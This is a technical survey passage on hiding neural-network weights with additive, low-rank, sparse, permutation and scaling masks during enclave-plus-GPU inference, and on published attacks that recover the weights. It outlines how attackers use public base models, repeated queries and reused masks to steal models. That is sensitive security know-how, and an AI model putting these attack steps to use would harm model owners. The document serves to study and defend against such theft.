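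Preparation helps much more with input masks, because every mask r is multiplied by the same W. Slalom still does a full multiplication for each mask. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by multiplying W once by a public matrix G and storing GW. Each mask r is then a sum of a few randomly chosen rows of G with random coefficients, and its correction rW is the same sum of rows of GW. The masks only look random, so the secrecy is computational. With a square matrix of 16,384 rows, the client's online work took 7.27 milliseconds, including checking the answer, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for the client to do the multiplication itself. So even the total computation for an input mask can be well below that for xW, at least when W is public, as in *Maverick*. A similar saving for weights would require a mask that looks random to the operator but that the secure hardware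 can multiply by quickly.

The simplest way to reduce the computation needed for xU is to give U a pattern, but a patterned mask cannot hide everything about W. A rank-8 mask is the product of a 14,336 × 8 matrix A and an 8 × 4,096 matrix B. The secure hardware computes xA first and multiplies the resulting eight numbers by B, which takes 8 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 147,456 multiplications, about 400 times fewer than a dense mask. A sparse mask that changes 1% of the weights needs about 587,000. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, most lightweight schemes scale, reorder or partly mask the weights and avoid dense secret transformations because recovery must take little computation.

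A designer can't judge a masking scheme by its multiplication count alone, because a correction that needs few multiplications can still take longer than the GPU's whole matrix multiplication. Zhou and colleagues timed several masks on a 768 × 768 layer with 768 tokens. Removing a rank-4 mask takes 96 times fewer multiplications than the layer, but it took the TEE 9.51 milliseconds, while the GPU's part took 0.24. Their prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so better code would probably narrow the gap.

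Multiplying W by a secret matrix instead of adding one has the same problem. Suppose the accelerator holds WT, where T is a secret invertible 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. It returns xWT, and the secure hardware must multiply this by the inverse of T to recover xW. For a dense T, this takes 16.8 million multiplications, none of which can be done before the input arrives. That is 29% of the work of computing xW on this layer, and it would be 100% on a square layer. T also hides less than U. For example, if a row of W is all zeros, so is the same row of WT.

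### One mask can serve every query

The owner can keep the same mask U for every query, although people sometimes say the trick fails for weights because a one-time pad works only once and U would have to be replaced each time. A mask must not be reused for a different message, so two different inputs x and x′ each need their own r. The weights are the same message in every query, and the accelerator receives W + U only once.

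In the example modulo 7, the accelerator holds a masked matrix with the rows (2, 3) and (6, 1). There are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible weight matrices W, and for each of them exactly one U would have produced it. If W were all zeros, for instance, U would equal the masked matrix. Since every U was equally likely, the masked matrix gives the operator no reason to prefer one W to another. Multiplying it by a thousand inputs does not change this, because the operator could have done those multiplications alone.

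The same holds for matrices of any size. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), which describes a protocol between a client with an input and a server with weights, calls this the one-time-mask property.

Cryptographers use long-lived masks of this kind to search encrypted databases. In the talk *To Search and Protect*, Halevi (2026) describes a client that generates a matrix R from a secret key and uploads M + R, where M holds the database records. The server uses this one masked matrix to answer every query q. The client never has to replace R, but it must compute R times q for each query, which is again the correction it cannot prepare in advance.

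For neural networks there is one condition, which concerns the activations. Suppose the accelerator receives x without a mask, and then the next layer's input, ReLU(xW), also without one. Every positive number in ReLU(xW) gives the operator a linear equation for one column of W, and after enough different inputs the equations determine W, however well U hides it. The secure hardware therefore has to mask the activations too, with a fresh r for every layer and query. Everything the accelerator receives is then uniformly random, whatever the weights are. (The network's final answers may still reveal something to whoever reads them.)

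### When reuse is dangerous

Reusing U becomes dangerous once it masks two different matrices. Suppose the owner fine-tunes the model, which changes W to W*, and sends W* + U. The operator can subtract the old masked matrix from the new one to get the exact change, W* − W. In the example, if the 2 in W becomes a 3, the masked matrix changes from rows (2, 3) and (6, 1) to rows (2, 3) and (0, 1). The only non-zero entry in the difference is 0 − 6 ≡ 1, so the operator learns that this weight went up by one and the others stayed the same.

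If the operator knows one of the two versions, the difference reveals the other. This could easily happen by accident, because many private models start as public ones. An owner might test the system with the public model masked by U, then load the private model under the same U. The operator would subtract the public weights from the first masked matrix to get U, then subtract U from the second to get the private weights.

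Training makes the problem worse because the weights change after every batch. In plain gradient descent on a single example, the change to W is the column vector xᵀ times the row vector of error signals δ, scaled by the learning rate, so every column of the change is a multiple of xᵀ. An operator who saw W + U before and after this step would learn the example's activations at that layer up to a scale factor, even if the secure hardware had masked those activations with a perfect one-time pad. With larger batches, the operator would see a sum of these products.

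A mask that covers several layers has the same weakness. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with a 14,336 × 4,096 weight matrix. If all of them shared one U, the operator could subtract any masked matrix from another and learn the difference between the two layers' weights. If the operator already knew one layer, perhaps because fine-tuning had left it unchanged, it could recover U and then the other 31 layers.

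The same mistake can occur within a single matrix. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* breaks a scheme that adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column of W. Each column looks well disguised by itself, but the shared vector leaves a pattern across the matrix that an attacker can estimate and remove.

Dense masks can easily avoid all of this. The secure hardware can derive a separate U for each layer and each version of the model from one short seed, and it has to send a new matrix after an update anyway. A dense weight mask is therefore ruled out for inference because computing xU takes too much work, not because the mask is insecure.

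### Changing the mask on every query

An owner might still prefer to replace the mask regularly, as people do with passwords. This is safe if each new mask is dense and drawn independently and uniformly at random. The operator collects W + U₁, W + U₂ and so on, but these masked matrices are also independent and uniform. Subtracting one from another gives U₁ − U₂, which does not depend on W.

Masking the weights also takes a lot of computation and data transfer. For the 14,336 × 4,096 layer, the secure hardware has to generate 58.7 million random numbers and add them to the weights, which is already about as many operations as computing xW for one token. It then has to send the masked weights, which are larger than the originals. With Slalom's 24-bit prime p, each masked weight takes up 24 bits regardless of its original size, because the sum is equally likely to be any number below p. The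 weights of Llama 3.1 8B would grow from 7.5 GB, at 8 bits each, to about 22.5 GB. Sending them over a 50 GB/s link would take 0.45 seconds per query, or per token if every token had its own masks.

The secure hardware could prepare masked copies overnight, as Slalom does with its corrections, but each copy would be 22.5 GB and serve only one query. The secure hardware would still have to compute xU₁ online for the first query and xU₂ for the second. Using a new mask for each query also wouldn't make W any safer, because one dense mask already hides W perfectly. If the operator obtained one mask, it could recover W from the copy that mask covered, and changing the mask afterwards would not help.

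Changing a structured mask between queries can make the weights easier to recover. Suppose a sparse mask alters a random 1% of the weights. A single masked copy shows the other 99% unaltered, but the operator can't be sure which ones they are. If each query uses a new sparse mask, the operator can compare copies and accept any value that appears at least twice in the same position. With three copies, this fails only where two or more masks overlap, which is about 17,500 of the 58.7 million weights. With five copies, it fails for about three weights.

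Low-rank masks fail after a few copies too. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be fresh rank-8 masks on the same W. Then

(W + L₁) − (W + L₂) = L₁ − L₂,

so the weights cancel and the operator gets a combination of two masks. Each column of L₁ is a mixture of the same 8 vectors, and so is each column of L₂, so the columns of L₁ − L₂ span a space of only 16 dimensions, out of 14,336. The first and third copies give another 16-dimensional space in the same way. Both spaces contain the 8 dimensions that belong to L₁, and for random masks they almost certainly have nothing else in common. The operator repeats this with the rows. Together, the column space and row space of L₁ fix how L₁ − L₂ splits into its two parts, so the operator can compute L₁ exactly and subtract it from the first copy to get W.

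Dense masks withstand this and low-rank masks do not because a dense mask adds far more unknowns. Each masked copy gives the operator 58.7 million equations, one per weight. A fresh dense mask also adds 58.7 million unknowns, so the operator never has enough equations to solve for the weights. A fresh rank-8 mask adds only about 147,000, and the unknown weights are the same in every copy, so two copies give 117.4 million equations for about 59 million unknowns. As the calculation above shows, the equations overlap, and the operator needs a third copy to determine the last few unknowns.

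Zhou and colleagues report that published schemes routinely refresh their masks to stop an attacker from accumulating observations under a single key. But they conclude that changing lightweight masks more often can make the model easier to steal. They also consider schemes that combine a sparse mask, a low-rank mask, column reordering and column rescaling, and renew all four for every copy. Once the attacker has matched up the columns, W again cancels when one copy is subtracted from another. Keeping a structured mask fixed prevents such comparisons, but it doesn't protect what a single copy already reveals.

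### Masking the input as well

Since the activations need masks anyway, it would be convenient if the input mask could also take care of xU. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, start from a scheme that masks both. The client sends the masked matrix once and a masked vector for each query. The server returns

(x + r)(W + U) = xW + rW + (x + r)U,

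and the client subtracts the last two terms. (They write the matrix to the left of the vector, but the algebra is the same.)

In the example, x + r = (2, 1) and W + U has the rows (2, 3) and (6, 1), so the accelerator returns (10, 7) ≡ (3, 0). The secure hardware subtracts the stored correction rW = (5, 1) and then (x + r)U = (16, 7) ≡ (2, 0), which leaves (−4, −1) ≡ (3, 6). It can compute rW before the input arrives, but not (x + r)U, which takes as many multiplications as xU did.

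Grouping the terms differently does not help. The secure hardware could compute r(W + U) in advance and subtract it, leaving x(W + U), but it would then need xU again. Either way, it still has to compute one product of U with a live vector.

The accelerator has x + r, but it cannot compute (x + r)U without U, and if it had U, it could subtract it from W + U to obtain W. The secure hardware therefore needs the product of a vector the accelerator knows and a matrix the accelerator must not know, which is the original problem with U in place of W. The secure hardware could add a second mask V and have the accelerator compute (x + r)(U + V), but it would then have to subtract (x + r)V. Every further mask would give the accelerator another full multiplication to do and leave the secure hardware with a correction as large as before.

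Braverman and Newman note that their starting scheme is secure but not clearly efficient, since the client has to do two matrix-vector multiplications itself. They address this by choosing masks with a hidden structure that lets the client compute both products efficiently. This requires assumptions about what the server can't compute.

The number of products that have to wait depends on what is new in each query. Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026), in *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, study a user who wants to multiply two private matrices A and B and masks both with low-rank matrices R and S. The server's answer expands to

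(A + R)(B + S) = AB + AS + RB + RS.

The user can compute RS in advance because both factors are masks, but can compute AS and RB only once the data is available. For n × n matrices and masks of rank r, computing AS and RB takes 4n²r multiplications in total. With n = 4,096 and r = 8, that is about 537 million, compared with 68.7 billion for computing AB by the ordinary method.

In neural network inference, B would be the weight matrix, which the secure hardware has from the start. It can therefore compute RB, the correction for the input mask, in the offline phase. This halves the number of multiplications needed online for the corrections, to about 268 million. AS, the correction for the weight mask, still can't be computed until the input A arrives.

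## What do masks that are cheap to remove leave visible?

A low-rank mask is one of several structured masks that secure hardware can remove quickly. Zhou and colleagues analyzed a group of published schemes that disguise weights with such masks and found that they are built from four operations: shuffling the columns of W, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a low-rank matrix. Each operation keeps the secure hardware's work small by leaving some property of W unchanged, which the operator can read from the masked matrix.

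### The four building blocks

**Column permutation.** The accelerator holds WΠ, where Π is a permutation matrix that puts the columns of W in a secret order. The outputs come back in that order, and the secure hardware restores the original one. Restoring it requires no arithmetic, but it took 4.12 milliseconds on the 768 × 768 layer that Zhou and colleagues timed.

Shuffling a layer's columns leaves every weight visible. It only reorders the network's internal units, and the network still computes the same function as long as the next layer's rows follow the same order. The operator lacks only the order that connects each layer to the next.

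**Column scaling** gives the accelerator WD, where D is a diagonal matrix of secret non-zero factors, one for each column. The secure hardware divides each output by its factor. Scaling changes the length of a column vector but leaves it on the same line, so the ratios between its entries stay visible. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2, 2) by 3 gives (3, 6, 6), which still has the ratio 1 : 2 : 2.

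With a sparse mask, the accelerator holds W + S, where S is zero almost everywhere, and the secure hardware subtracts xS from the output. Every weight where S is zero stays visible.

With a low-rank mask, the accelerator holds W + AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, and the secure hardware subtracts (xA)B from the result. The mask can shift the columns of W in only r dimensions. Suppose r = 1 and A is the column (1, 1, 1). The mask then adds the same number to every entry of a column, which might turn (5, 2, 9) into (9, 6, 13). The second entry is still 3 less than the first, and the third is still 7 more than the second. In practice A is secret, but the same A is used for every column of W.

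The table shows each mask applied to the Llama 3 8B layer with 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, where computing xW takes 58.7 million multiplications per token.

| Mask | Accelerator holds | Secure hardware's work per token | Secret bits in the mask | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | WΠ | moving 4,096 outputs | 43,000 | every column, in the wrong order |
| Scaling | WD | 4,096 divisions | 66,000 | the direction of every column |
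| Sparse, 1% of entries | W + S | 587,000 multiplications | 9.4 million | 99% of the entries |
| Low-rank, r = 8 | W + AB | 147,000 multiplications | 2.4 million | everything outside 8 of 14,336 dimensions |

### How little the masks keep secret

The secret bits in the table measure how much the operator doesn't know about the mask. There are 4,096! ways to order 4,096 columns, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 43,000, so it takes about 43,000 bits to specify one of them. (The other rows assume 8 bits for each changed entry of a sparse mask and 16 bits for each scaling factor or low-rank entry.)

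At 8 bits each, the layer's weights take up 470 million bits. Anyone who has both the masked matrix and the mask can calculate W, so once the operator has the masked matrix, his remaining uncertainty about W can't exceed the number of secret bits in the mask. For a permutation, that limit is less than 0.01% of the size of the weights. Using all four masks raises the limit to about 12 million bits, or 2.5%.

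This rules out perfect secrecy, but it doesn't by itself make theft practical. An ordinary encryption key has 128 or 256 bits and can protect many gigabytes, because no known attack is much better than trying every key. Trying every permutation would be hopeless too, since 4,096! has more than 13,000 digits. But the operator doesn't have to guess the whole permutation at once. If he can recognise single columns, he can work out the order piece by piece. With a good cipher, an attacker can't tell whether part of a guessed key is right.

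### The schemes built from them

The simplest of these schemes is Soter, which Shen and colleagues designed for image networks and transformers on edge devices. It multiplies all the weights of a layer by one secret number, sends about 80% of the suitable layers, chosen at random, to the GPU, and keeps the rest in the enclave. Soter replaces the secret numbers periodically. Shen and colleagues estimate, by analogy with the Hill cipher (a classical cipher based on matrix multiplication), that one number can safely be used for n² queries, where n is the size of the matrix.

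The number of queries hardly matters, though, because a single masked copy shows the ratio between any two weights in the layer. A new secret number only produces another multiple of the same matrix. The operator can see which weights are zero and which are largest, so Soter misses the semantic security that Shen and colleagues set as their goal, at least for the layers on the GPU.

Later designers used other building blocks. The table below relies on the classification by Zhou and colleagues. Its ShadowNet entry also draws on the formulas for nine schemes that Wang, Dong and colleagues compiled in *Game of Arrows* (2025).

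| Scheme | Building blocks | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude (2021) | sparse mask | changes about 1% of the weights |
| Soter (2022) | scaling | one factor for the whole layer |
| NNSplitter (2023) | sparse mask | changes about 0.002% of the weights |
| ShadowNet (2023) | permutation, scaling | also adds a dense mask, which the GPU helps to remove |
| TransLinkGuard (2024) | permutation | neighbouring layers have different orders |
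| TSQP (2025) | scaling | also trains the weights to look less like a public model's |
| LoRO (2025) | low-rank mask | designed for language models |
| ArrowCloak (2025) | permutation, scaling, low-rank mask | rank 1 |

ShadowNet is the only one of these schemes with a dense additive mask. Correcting for such a mask would normally take as much computation as the layer itself, so ShadowNet has the GPU do part of it. According to Zhou and colleagues, this exposes information about the mask that helps an attacker.

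A designer might hope to make up for the weakness of each block by stacking many of them. Zhou and colleagues prove that this achieves little, because any affordable stack can be rewritten as

(W + S + L)DΠ,

with one sparse mask S, one low-rank mask L, one scaling D and one permutation Π. For example, shuffling the columns twice is the same as shuffling them once in a different order, and the sum of a rank-2 and a rank-3 mask has rank at most 5. An attack that works on this one formula therefore covers every scheme that uses only these blocks.

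### Why a public base model makes the leak worse

Many private models are fine-tuned from public ones, which the operator can also download. The operator can often tell which public model the owner used, because the layer shapes are visible and researchers have developed methods for identifying a model's origin.

Fine-tuning barely changes the directions of the columns. Wang and colleagues compared columns from three fine-tuned models with those of their public originals by cosine distance, which is 0 for two columns that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from its own original, an angle of about 2 degrees. The next closest public column was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees. A column picked at random was 0.995 away, because unrelated directions in several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

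An attacker can therefore use the public model to identify each masked column, because permutation and scaling don't change the columns' directions. Comparing the lengths of the masked and public columns then gives a rough estimate of the scaling factor. A sparse mask also hides less than it seems to, because the public model contains a good approximation of every weight that the mask changed.

Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can't change the weights much because the private model needs the public model's general abilities. TSQP adds a term to the training objective to push the weights further from the public ones. Wang and colleagues say that this term has to stay weak or the model loses accuracy, and that TSQP was only slightly harder to attack than the other schemes.

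*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* shows how much its attack on a masked model depends on having the right public model. The target was a masked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. With the original public GPT-2 as a reference, the attack put all the columns in the right order, and the recovered model was 91.06% accurate. With an independently trained GPT-2 as the reference, the attack placed 0.09% of the columns correctly, and the recovered model was 51.83% accurate, about the same as random guessing.

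An owner who trains a model from scratch and never publishes a version of it is therefore better off. Wang and colleagues say that the older lightweight schemes may be good enough for such an owner, but they did not test this. The masked matrices would still reveal everything listed in the last column of the first table.

### What attackers recovered

Researchers usually judge an attack by the stolen model's accuracy on the task for which the owner fine-tuned it. They compare this with the accuracy achieved by two other attackers, one who has the unmasked weights and one who ignores the masked weights and fine-tunes the public model on a small set of labelled examples. A perfect mask would leave the operator no better off than the second attacker.

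Wang and colleagues tested Soter, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo, which shuffles and scales weights. They used seven datasets and four models: BERT (a language model for classifying text), two sizes of GPT-2 and the image model ViT. Their attacker could label less than 1% as many examples as the owner had used for training. On average, the stolen models were 1.67 times as accurate as models built without the weights, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who had the unmasked weights. With the largest model, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the attacker's accuracy on film reviews was about 95% against every scheme, the same as with unmasked weights and up from 67% without weights.

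These schemes had looked secure because their designers had used a weaker test, in which the attacker loads the masked weights unchanged and tries to repair the model by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues repeated this test and got models only 0.64 times as accurate as those of the attacker without weights. The masked weights are a worse starting point than the public model, but this shows only that they don't work as a model while masked. They can still contain nearly all the information needed to rebuild the model.

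Zhou and colleagues extended the tests to sparse and low-rank masks and to two newer Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives averages over ten combinations of model and task.

| What the attacker faced | Accuracy of the stolen model |
|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| All four building blocks together | 90.0% |
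| Unmasked weights | 91.1% |
| No weights | 62.5% |

With all four blocks combined, the attacker did about one percentage point worse than with unmasked weights. That difference is hardly more than noise, because each figure comes from a single run and some models stolen from masked weights did slightly better than those stolen from unmasked weights.

In the combined test, the owner kept the sparse mask fixed and regularly replaced the other three. This helped the attacker, who could compare the copies. In a closer analysis of BERT, the researchers recovered the low-rank masks almost exactly (99.97% similarity) and found over 99% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed. They argue that the attack would still work if the owner also replaced the sparse mask, but they report no measurements of this.

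These experiments all used fairly small models, mostly on classification tasks. Small errors in the recovered weights might do more harm to a model that writes long texts. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, recovered image generators drew the right subject but got some accessories and background patterns wrong, which hints at this problem. Larger layers are unlikely to make the masks safer, however, because the properties that survive masking don't depend on the size of the matrix.

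### ArrowCloak and its shared direction

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak to fix the weakness they found. It changes the direction of each column of W by adding a multiple of a secret vector v, which is a weighted sum of the columns. Column wᵢ becomes pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv, where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers, and the columns are then shuffled into a secret order. To undo the mask, the secure hardware has to compute the single number xv for each token and subtract the right multiple of it from each output.

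In their own test, ArrowCloak seemed to work. The masked columns were almost as far from the public ones as random columns would be, and the same attack now produced models only 1.10 times as accurate as those of an attacker without the weights. On a machine with Intel SGX, ArrowCloak was on average 2.83 times faster than running the whole model inside the enclave. It took about 46% longer than Slalom, which doesn't hide the weights. Recovering the outputs took 41% of ArrowCloak's time, and the GPU's computation took 16%.

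The mask was weak because every column received a multiple of the same v. In BERT, where most columns have 768 entries, this changes one dimension and leaves the other 767 untouched. The shared direction is also easy to distinguish from the weights because v is a sum of many columns, which makes the mask much larger than the weights it covers. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* predicts that the shared direction will stand out even more in wider matrices, unless the columns largely cancel out in the sum.

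The attack in that paper needed one masked copy and the public model, but no queries or labelled examples. Across six combinations of model and task, it recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the column order. The three recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The whole attack took less than 12 seconds with BERT.

Wang and colleagues had also argued for ArrowCloak's security by relating it to learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is infeasible to solve at suitable sizes. Wang and colleagues showed that ArrowCloak's equation can be written in a similar form, but this proves nothing about its difficulty, since easy problems can be written that way too. They would have needed to show that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve learning with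 errors.

The comparison also fails because the known matrix in learning with errors is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it, whereas in ArrowCloak both come from the private model's weights. Wang and colleagues had checked that the supposed errors, the differences between public and private weights, follow a bell curve and are large enough. BERT passed both checks in all 73 protected layers, and the attack still recovered its entire column order.

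### What a higher rank costs

ArrowCloak's mask has rank 1, so the obvious fix is to use more secret vectors. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* tested this with BERT on film reviews. The last column of the table compares the amount of arithmetic needed to remove the mask with the amount needed to run all the protected layers inside the secure hardware.

| Rank of the mask | Column order recovered | Same answers as the original model | Work to remove the mask |
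|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With only two possible answers, 48% agreement is no better than chance, so a mask of rank 512 does protect the model against this attack. But at that rank, the secure hardware does as much arithmetic as it would without an accelerator. The attack also still put nearly all the columns in the right order, because the mask left 256 of the 768 dimensions uncovered, which was enough to recognise the columns.

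The middle rows don't offer a good compromise either. At rank 256, the secure hardware still does half of the original work, and the thief has a model that agrees with the original three times out of four. He could probably improve it with some labelled examples, which this attack did not use. On slow secure hardware, the time spent sending data back and forth would also reduce what the owner saves.

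### Masks that mix columns

Other designers have tried to hide the columns by mixing them with one another. GroupCover (2024) sorts the columns into groups and multiplies each group by a secret matrix, so every visible column is a blend of many. This hides the original directions better, but with groups of 256 columns, for example, the secure hardware needs 256 multiplications for each output. GroupCover also forms its groups according to the distances between columns, so a public model with nearly the same columns may help an attacker guess which ones belong together, according to Zhou and colleagues.

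Their own proposal mixes only two columns at a time, which takes a few multiplications per output. Mixing columns alone would leave a trace, because the two new columns lie in the same plane as the two old ones. So they also mix the rows in pairs, with a matching change to the input, and add a sparse mask and a low-rank mask. In their prototype, the protected computation for one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

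Against this combination, their attack produced models with an average accuracy of 62%, about what an attacker could achieve without the weights. But with the smaller Qwen model on film reviews, the stolen model was still 1.31 times as accurate as one made without weights. In other cases the ratio was as low as 0.78, which means that using the masked weights made the stolen model less accurate. A real attacker who noticed this could ignore the masked weights and bring the ratio back to 1.

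Zhou and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the new masks, and they say they don't claim universal security or offer a formal guarantee. Their caution is justified because ArrowCloak had also passed a test against the attack it was designed to stop. The new masks also still add little secret information. For the Llama layer in the first table, mixing both rows and columns in pairs adds fewer than a million secret bits, or about 0.2% of the size of the weights.

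ConvShatter, the masking scheme in *MirageNet*, is designed for convolutional image networks. It subtracts a secret mixture of random kernels from each real kernel (the small grid of weights in a convolution). The GPU receives these masked kernels, the random kernels and some decoys, all in shuffled order. The secure hardware holds the secret mixture and uses it to add the missing part back to the outputs.

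In tests with four image networks, stolen models were 0.56 times as accurate as those of an attacker without weights, compared with 1.14 times for GroupCover. ConvShatter kept about 71% of the speed of the same system without masks, and GroupCover 56%. (Another efficiency figure, a 16% reduction in overhead, still has a note beside it in the abstract telling the writers to replace it with the real value.)

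The published algorithm subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer, so masking changes the difference between two real kernels only by reordering their channels. This is a low-rank mask, with rank 1. The tests included comparisons with a public model and searches for decoys, but not the kind of attack on a shared mask that broke ArrowCloak. *MirageNet* leaves the extension to attention, and so to language models, for future work.

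*SLIM*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues, presents a scheme for language models that mixes columns with small reflection matrices, known as Householder matrices, and shuffles them repeatedly. Disguised activations can pass through several disguised layers before they return to the secure hardware, which saves much of the time that other schemes spend on transfers. The paper reports speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier masking schemes, along with robust security.

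Reflections and permutations don't change a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main axes. If SLIM disguises the weights with these two operations alone, the operator can compute the singular values of every W from the masked copy. It isn't clear that a thief could do much with them, but he could use them to tell apart two candidate models of the same size, which already counts as a failure under Tramèr and Boneh's definition of model privacy.

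## What do repeated queries reveal?

Structured masks fail because the operator can read part of W from the masked copy. Even if the owner prevents this by using a dense mask or keeping W inside the secure hardware, the operator can still work out W if he sees the layer's inputs and outputs.

### Solving for the weights

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The operator knows the size of W and nothing else about it. He sees the input (1, 2) produce the output (7, 11), and later the input (3, 1) produce (11, 8). If a and b are the weights in the first column of W, then

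a + 2b = 7
3a + b = 11,

and the only solution is a = 3 and b = 2. For the second column, c + 2d = 11 and 3c + d = 8, so c = 1 and d = 5. Two queries have revealed all four weights exactly.

The second input helps only if it is not a multiple of the first. If it had been (2, 4), the output would have been (14, 22), which the operator could have predicted by doubling the first output. He would still have had only one independent equation for the two unknowns in each column.

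In general, a layer with m inputs takes m linearly independent input vectors, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. If these vectors are the rows of a square matrix X and the outputs are the rows of Y, then Y = XW, so W = X⁻¹Y. The number of outputs makes no difference, because each input vector gives one equation for every column. In the Llama 3 8B layer with 14,336 inputs, each token supplies one vector, so 112 prompts of 128 tokens could be enough to determine all 58.7 million weights. (It would probably take more, since activations from ordinary text tend to resemble one another, and rounding errors then matter.)

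The operator may see only the next layer's input, after the non-linear step. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) point out in *SLIP-SEC* that in the worst case this step is reversible, so he can undo it and get the same equations. ReLU is reversible only for positive numbers, which it leaves unchanged. If half the outputs are positive, he needs about twice as many inputs.

An attacker needs fewer queries to recover a weight matrix W if he already knows most of it. *SLIP-SEC* is the formal companion to *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), which splits a weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces. A trusted machine keeps the few largest pieces and an untrusted machine gets the rest. Refael and colleagues show that if the trusted machine keeps only the largest piece, an attacker can solve for it with a small number of queries.

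### Why the activations need masks too

Inputs can be hidden without hiding the weights, as Slalom shows, but hiding the weights also requires hiding the activations between layers, even when the user's privacy is not a concern. On a phone, for example, the operator may have typed the prompt himself. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not try to keep input data private, since it belongs to the device's owner, but still disguises the input and all the intermediate results before they reach the GPU.

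Hiding either the input or the output of each layer is enough to protect its weights. Jain and colleagues send the first layer's input to the untrusted machine unmasked, because both machines already have it, and mask the activations from then on. The untrusted machine therefore doesn't have the first layer's output. It has the model's answer, but not the activations from which the last layer computed it. No scheme can protect a model that consists of a single linear layer, because its input is the user's question and its output is the answer.

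According to Saini and colleagues, Soter sends activations to the GPU unmasked. It keeps some layers inside the enclave, so the operator never sees their weights in any form. But if the layers before and after one of these both run on the GPU, the operator can work out the hidden layer's input from the layer before it and read its output as it enters the layer after it. With enough queries, he could solve for the hidden weights, at least up to a constant factor.

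Disguises that take little compute don't work well for activations either. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies services in which a client and a server run a model together using cryptography instead of secure hardware. Non-linear steps account for 75% to 90% of the delay there, so some designers let the client compute these steps on unencrypted activations, which makes inference tens of times faster. To protect the weights, the server shuffles the activations into a new random order each time.

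A vector of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, too many for the client to guess the right one. But shuffling doesn't change the numbers, so if two queries produce nearly the same activations, the client can match the numbers by their values. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and then solved for the weights, using about $1 worth of queries. They recovered the rows and columns in a different order from the originals, but this doesn't change what the model computes.

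### Who can make the masks

One-time pads hide activations properly, but a language model needs a fresh mask r for each token at every masked layer, and each mask needs its own correction term. If the accelerator holds a disguised matrix W′, the correction is rW′. Whoever computes it has to know r, and can therefore unmask the activations and start collecting equations for W.

With a public model, a user could prepare the corrections on any computer he trusts. On somebody else's device, the owner of a secret model can trust only the secure hardware, because the operator controls every other processor. DarKnight's method of spreading mixtures over several accelerators doesn't help, since it relies on the accelerators not sharing data, and here they would all belong to the same person.

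Saini and colleagues measured how long the secure hardware takes to do this work. They protected Llama 3 8B in the style of TransLinkGuard, masking the input to one layer in each of the model's 32 blocks. That layer has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. They then compared fresh masks with a shortcut that recombines ten stored masks.

| | Fresh masks | Ten stored masks |
|---|---|---|
| Secure memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
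| Computation per layer for one token | over 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, batch of eight | 0.5 | 18.6 |

### Recombining a few stored masks

In the shortcut, the secure hardware prepares K random masks and their corrections when it starts up. For each token, it draws K random coefficients, multiplies each stored mask by one of them, and adds the results to get r. Combining the corrections with the same coefficients gives rW′, because multiplication by W′ is linear.

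The enclave's memory limits K, the number of masks per layer. A mask and its correction together have 14,336 + 4,096 numbers, or about 74 kB at four bytes each, and each of the 32 layers needs its own table. An enclave with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 masks per layer, and fewer after reserving space for other data; Saini and colleagues used ten.

All the masks made this way are combinations of the same ten vectors, so they lie in a ten-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space. Once the operator has seen enough masked vectors to identify that subspace, the masks hide only the part of each activation that lies inside it, and the operator can see the other 14,326 dimensions. A low-rank weight mask has the same flaw.

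In Saini and colleagues' simulations, the attack always worked when the attacker had ten samples of the masks and never worked with fewer. Recovering the secrets of one layer took about 6.2 minutes for Llama 3 8B and about 101 minutes for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the secure hardware. Unlike the attacks on permuted and rescaled weights, this attack did not require a public base model.

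This attacker chooses the vectors that the secure hardware masks, which he can do because they come from a GPU he controls. Secure hardware that checked the GPU's answers, as Slalom's does, would make this harder. Saini and colleagues infer that TransLinkGuard would use a small stored set, because they think it would need one to run large language models at a useful speed. Soter and TSQP do use such sets, but for test vectors that check whether the GPU has computed correctly. A second attack, on that use, let the GPU recognise the test vectors and falsify everything else.

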